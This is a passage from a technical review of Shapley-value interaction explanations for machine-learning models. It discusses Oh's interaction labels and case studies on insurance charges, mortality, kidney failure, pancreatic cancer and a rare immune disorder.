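| AND, both findings | 20 | 40 | 20 | Amplified |
| OR, both findings | 20 | 0 | 20 | Redundant |
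| AND, fever but no cough | 20 | 0 | −20 | Gated |

A feature is amplified if its effect is larger in context. If its effect is smaller, it is redundant when the other features supply at least half of what it lost, and gated otherwise. The last two rows are the patients from the earlier example, who had the same interaction score of −20 but get different labels here.

The remaining labels are "reversed", for a feature whose effect changes sign in context, and "inactive", for a feature whose effect is too small to report. By default, Oh ignores average effects smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output.

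Like the interaction scores, the labels depend on the background data. An example is a patient with both findings, scored by the model that returns 40 for exactly one finding and 0 otherwise. Compared with a reference patient who has neither finding, fever adds 40 points alone and subtracts 40 in context, so it is labeled reversed. With the balanced background data, fever's standalone effect averages 0 and its effect in context is −20, so it is labeled amplified.

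To test the labels, Oh wrote functions whose logic determines each feature's correct label, then trained models on them. The method correctly labelled 98% of amplified features, 97% of standalone features and all reversed features, but only 76% of gated and 74% of redundant features. A rule based on a feature's own score and its interaction score got none of the gated or redundant features right. This makes the rule look worse than it is, because it never chooses between those two labels. Choosing between them at random would have got about half of these features right.

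A full set of n-Shapley values contains the information needed for the labels, so someone who has already calculated these values could add the labels without running the model again. When Oh applied the same rules to n-Shapley values, overall accuracy was 84% to 91%, compared with 86% to 88% for Oh's own method.

Oh also reports that labels for the trained models agreed with labels for the true functions in 95% of cases. Both sets of labels came from the same method, so the agreement mainly shows that the models had learned the functions' behaviour and does not measure how often the labels are correct. Agreement fell to between 60% and 70% when Oh lowered the threshold for a relevant effect to a hundredth of the standard deviation.

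### Similar Shapley values, different labels

Oh then trained random forests on four real datasets and compared features that had nearly the same SHAP value, meaning the same sign and a difference of at most 10%. Each comparison involved two features, or the same feature in two cases. The labels differed in 45% of comparisons for medical insurance, 51% for wine quality, 51% for bicycle rentals and 57% for Californian house prices. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it was labelled standalone in one and amplified in the other.

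These figures leave out inactive features and uncertain labels, which together made up about three quarters of the data. For comparison, the label frequencies in the study imply that two entries drawn at random from the four datasets combined would have different labels about two thirds of the time. Similar SHAP values therefore make it somewhat more likely, but far from certain, that two features act in the same way.

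Given only a feature's SHAP value, a classifier predicted the feature's label correctly 37% of the time, worse than always choosing the most common label (47%). Splitting the SHAP value into a main effect and an interaction part raised the classifier's accuracy to 76%. Adding the total for all the other features helped it tell redundant features from gated ones, raising its accuracy on those two labels from 66% to 96%.

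The labels did not improve the ranking of features. When Oh replaced the top-ranked features with background values, the predictions changed by similar amounts whether the ranking came from SHAP, LIME or the new method.

### Smoking and body-mass index

The insurance data record the medical charges of 1,338 people. Oh trained a random forest on them and explained its predictions for 50 people. Smoking had the largest effect, and its strongest interaction by far was with body-mass index (BMI).

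For the smokers, the average standalone effect of smoking was about $18,800. The interaction added an average of $7,198 for those with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracted an average of $8,804 for those with a BMI below 30. Smoking therefore raised the predicted charges by roughly $26,000 in the higher-BMI group and $10,000 in the lower-BMI group.

The interaction changes sign at a BMI of 30, but smoking raises the predicted cost on both sides of that threshold. The negative interaction for lighter smokers means only that smoking adds less to their predicted cost than it does for the average person in the background data. If the background data had included only people with a BMI below 30, this interaction would have been much closer to 0. Only seven of the 50 people were smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

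As a check, Oh changed each person's smoking status and reran the model. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with smoking's effect in context. This is weaker support than it seems, because for a yes-or-no feature, the effect in context is the same change in the prediction multiplied by the share of background people with the opposite status. The two are therefore bound to be closely related.

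### Mortality and kidney disease

The mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues used 79 measurements from 14,407 people who took part in a US health survey between 1971 and 1974. By 1992, 4,785 of them had died. The model added up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees to predict the logarithm of each person's hazard, or rate of death. Each tree made at most four splits in a row, so no interaction on the log scale could involve more than four features.

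Being male added about 0.6 to the log-hazard, which multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.8. Being about seven years older had the same effect. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted death rate by 22% to 82%, depending on the person.

Lundberg and colleagues found this variation by plotting each person's SHAP value for blood pressure against their blood pressure reading. The points were spread out vertically because people with the same reading had different SHAP values. In an additive model, those people would have the same value, and the points would lie on a single curve. Using SHAP interaction values, the researchers confirmed that most of the spread came from age and also found the interaction between age and sex described earlier.

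The kidney model used 333 features from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients to predict kidney failure within four years. In this model, white blood cell count interacted with blood urea nitrogen. The tree algorithm made the analysis practical, because sampling would have taken almost two days of computing time to calculate the Shapley values for this dataset and more than three years to calculate the interaction values.

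The researchers compared explanation methods on the kidney data, and their tree method did best overall across 21 measures. Eighteen of these measured how the model's output or accuracy changed when the researchers kept or removed the top-ranked features. The other three were speed, whether the attributions add up to the prediction, and consistency. Shapley values have the last two properties by definition. None of the 21 measured whether a method finds interactions.

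The same group later developed IMPACT, a framework described in *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*. IMPACT also explains boosted trees with SHAP values, but these values add up to log-odds instead of log-hazards, so the same interaction may differ in size between the two scales.

### Pancreatic cancer in Taiwan

Tsai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer*, analysed 8,864 patients from Taiwan's national cancer registry. Boosted trees predicted survival better than the other methods they tried. They retrained the model 15 times and averaged the SHAP interaction values for all pairs of features, so that random variation in training would not determine the ranking.

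The strongest interactions involved surgery, chemotherapy, tumour type and stage. Chemotherapy was associated with the largest reduction in predicted mortality in adenocarcinoma, the highest-risk tumour type. The reduction was greater in advanced disease and increased with age up to about 65. Surgery was associated with a larger reduction in early-stage disease.

To see whether missing data affected the results, the researchers repeated the analysis on five versions of the dataset with the gaps filled in. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.95 for the ranking of features and 0.89 for the ranking of interactions. A τ of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs of interactions were ranked in the same order. The interaction ranking was only slightly less stable than the feature ranking, although all five versions contained the same patients.

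The study's confidence intervals are very narrow. Patients who had surgery had 0.468 times the death rate of those who did not, with an interval of 0.467 to 0.470. For a cohort of this size, such an interval probably reflects only the variation in SHAP values within one fitted model, and not the uncertainty about what the model would have learned from other patients. The study's estimates also do not measure the effect of treatment, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill a patient is.

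The researchers also fitted a conventional survival model with and without all the pairwise interactions, and including them barely changed its accuracy. The boosted trees' better predictions may therefore have come mostly from nonlinear effects of single features, such as the faster rise in mortality after age 65, or from interactions among three or more features.

### Diagnosing a rare immune disorder

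Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, built the interactions into the model itself. They wanted to identify patients with activated PI3Kδ syndrome (APDS), a genetic immune disorder that affects an estimated one or two people per million. Their data, from a Paris hospital, covered 29 patients with APDS and 193 without it. Software extracted 2,563 symptoms and other findings from the clinical notes.

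Their model is a logistic regression with a coefficient for each finding and each pair of findings. They wrote the terms so that the coefficients are Shapley interaction indices. For two yes-or-no findings, the term for the pair is

fever · cough − (fever + cough) / 2

The interaction term for a pair of findings is −½ for a patient with exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. A model that adds 80 points only when a patient has both fever and cough would have coefficients of 40 for fever, 40 for cough and 80 for the pair. A patient with only a fever would then get 40 − 80/2 = 0, and a patient with both findings would get 40 + 40 = 80.

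The coefficient of 40 for fever is therefore its Shapley value, which includes half of the interaction. Fever on its own contributes nothing in this example. Alsaidi and colleagues describe such coefficients as independent contributions, which is misleading when interactions are strong.

The table compares their model with a neural network and with an ordinary logistic regression without interactions. The figures are averages over five rounds of cross-validation.

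| Measure | Logistic regression | Neural network | With pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of APDS patients found | 0.860 | 0.893 | 0.933 |
| Share of other patients ruled out | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |

The interactions helped the model find more of the 29 patients with APDS, but only about two more than ordinary logistic regression did. They did not improve the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with APDS above the others.

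A clinical expert reviewed the 30 findings with the strongest interactions and recognised 17 as core signs of APDS. Five of the core signs, including an enlarged spleen and a low lymphocyte count, had mostly negative interactions with other findings. Alsaidi and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, because each of these signs is already strong evidence of the disease.

Less reassuringly, "tetanus" counted as evidence for APDS, apparently because the software had picked up vaccination records. Allergy and fluid around the lungs counted against APDS, although the expert associated both with it.

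Alsaidi and colleagues tried to exclude unstable interactions by dropping any that were non-zero in fewer than 70% of the cross-validation rounds. But their model used a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients but usually doesn't make them exactly 0, so this filter would remove few interactions. The study also had only 222 patients for about 3.3 million possible pairs of findings. The researchers acknowledge that confirming the interactions will require more patients with APDS.

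### Do interaction explanations help people?

An accurate interaction score is useful to a doctor only if she can understand and act on it. None of the medical studies above tested whether interaction explanations improved anyone's decisions.

Lundberg and colleagues studied how 33 people assign credit. Participants saw "sickness scores" that depended on fever and cough but not on headache, and they divided each score among the three symptoms. The 12 cases covered AND, OR, exclusive-or and additive models. The consensus matched the Shapley values in every case.

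As in the earlier studies of fever and cough, symmetry largely determines the answers. If the reference is a healthy person with no symptoms, a single relevant symptom gets all the credit, two share it equally, and headache gets none. Someone could give the same answers without considering interactions.

The user studies described earlier come closer to answering the question, but the Mahé study measured only which explanations people preferred, and the LIMETREE study had only eight participants.

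Oh did not test the six labels on users but proposes a study of whether they help people anticipate a model's behaviour. The AND and OR models would suit such a study. Participants would need to see the interaction of 80 or −80, as well as the Shapley values of 40 and 40, to work out what removing the fever would do, and the study could measure how many of those shown both did so. Testing whether that understanding leads doctors to better decisions would need a separate trial with real or simulated patients, including some for whom the model's prediction is wrong.
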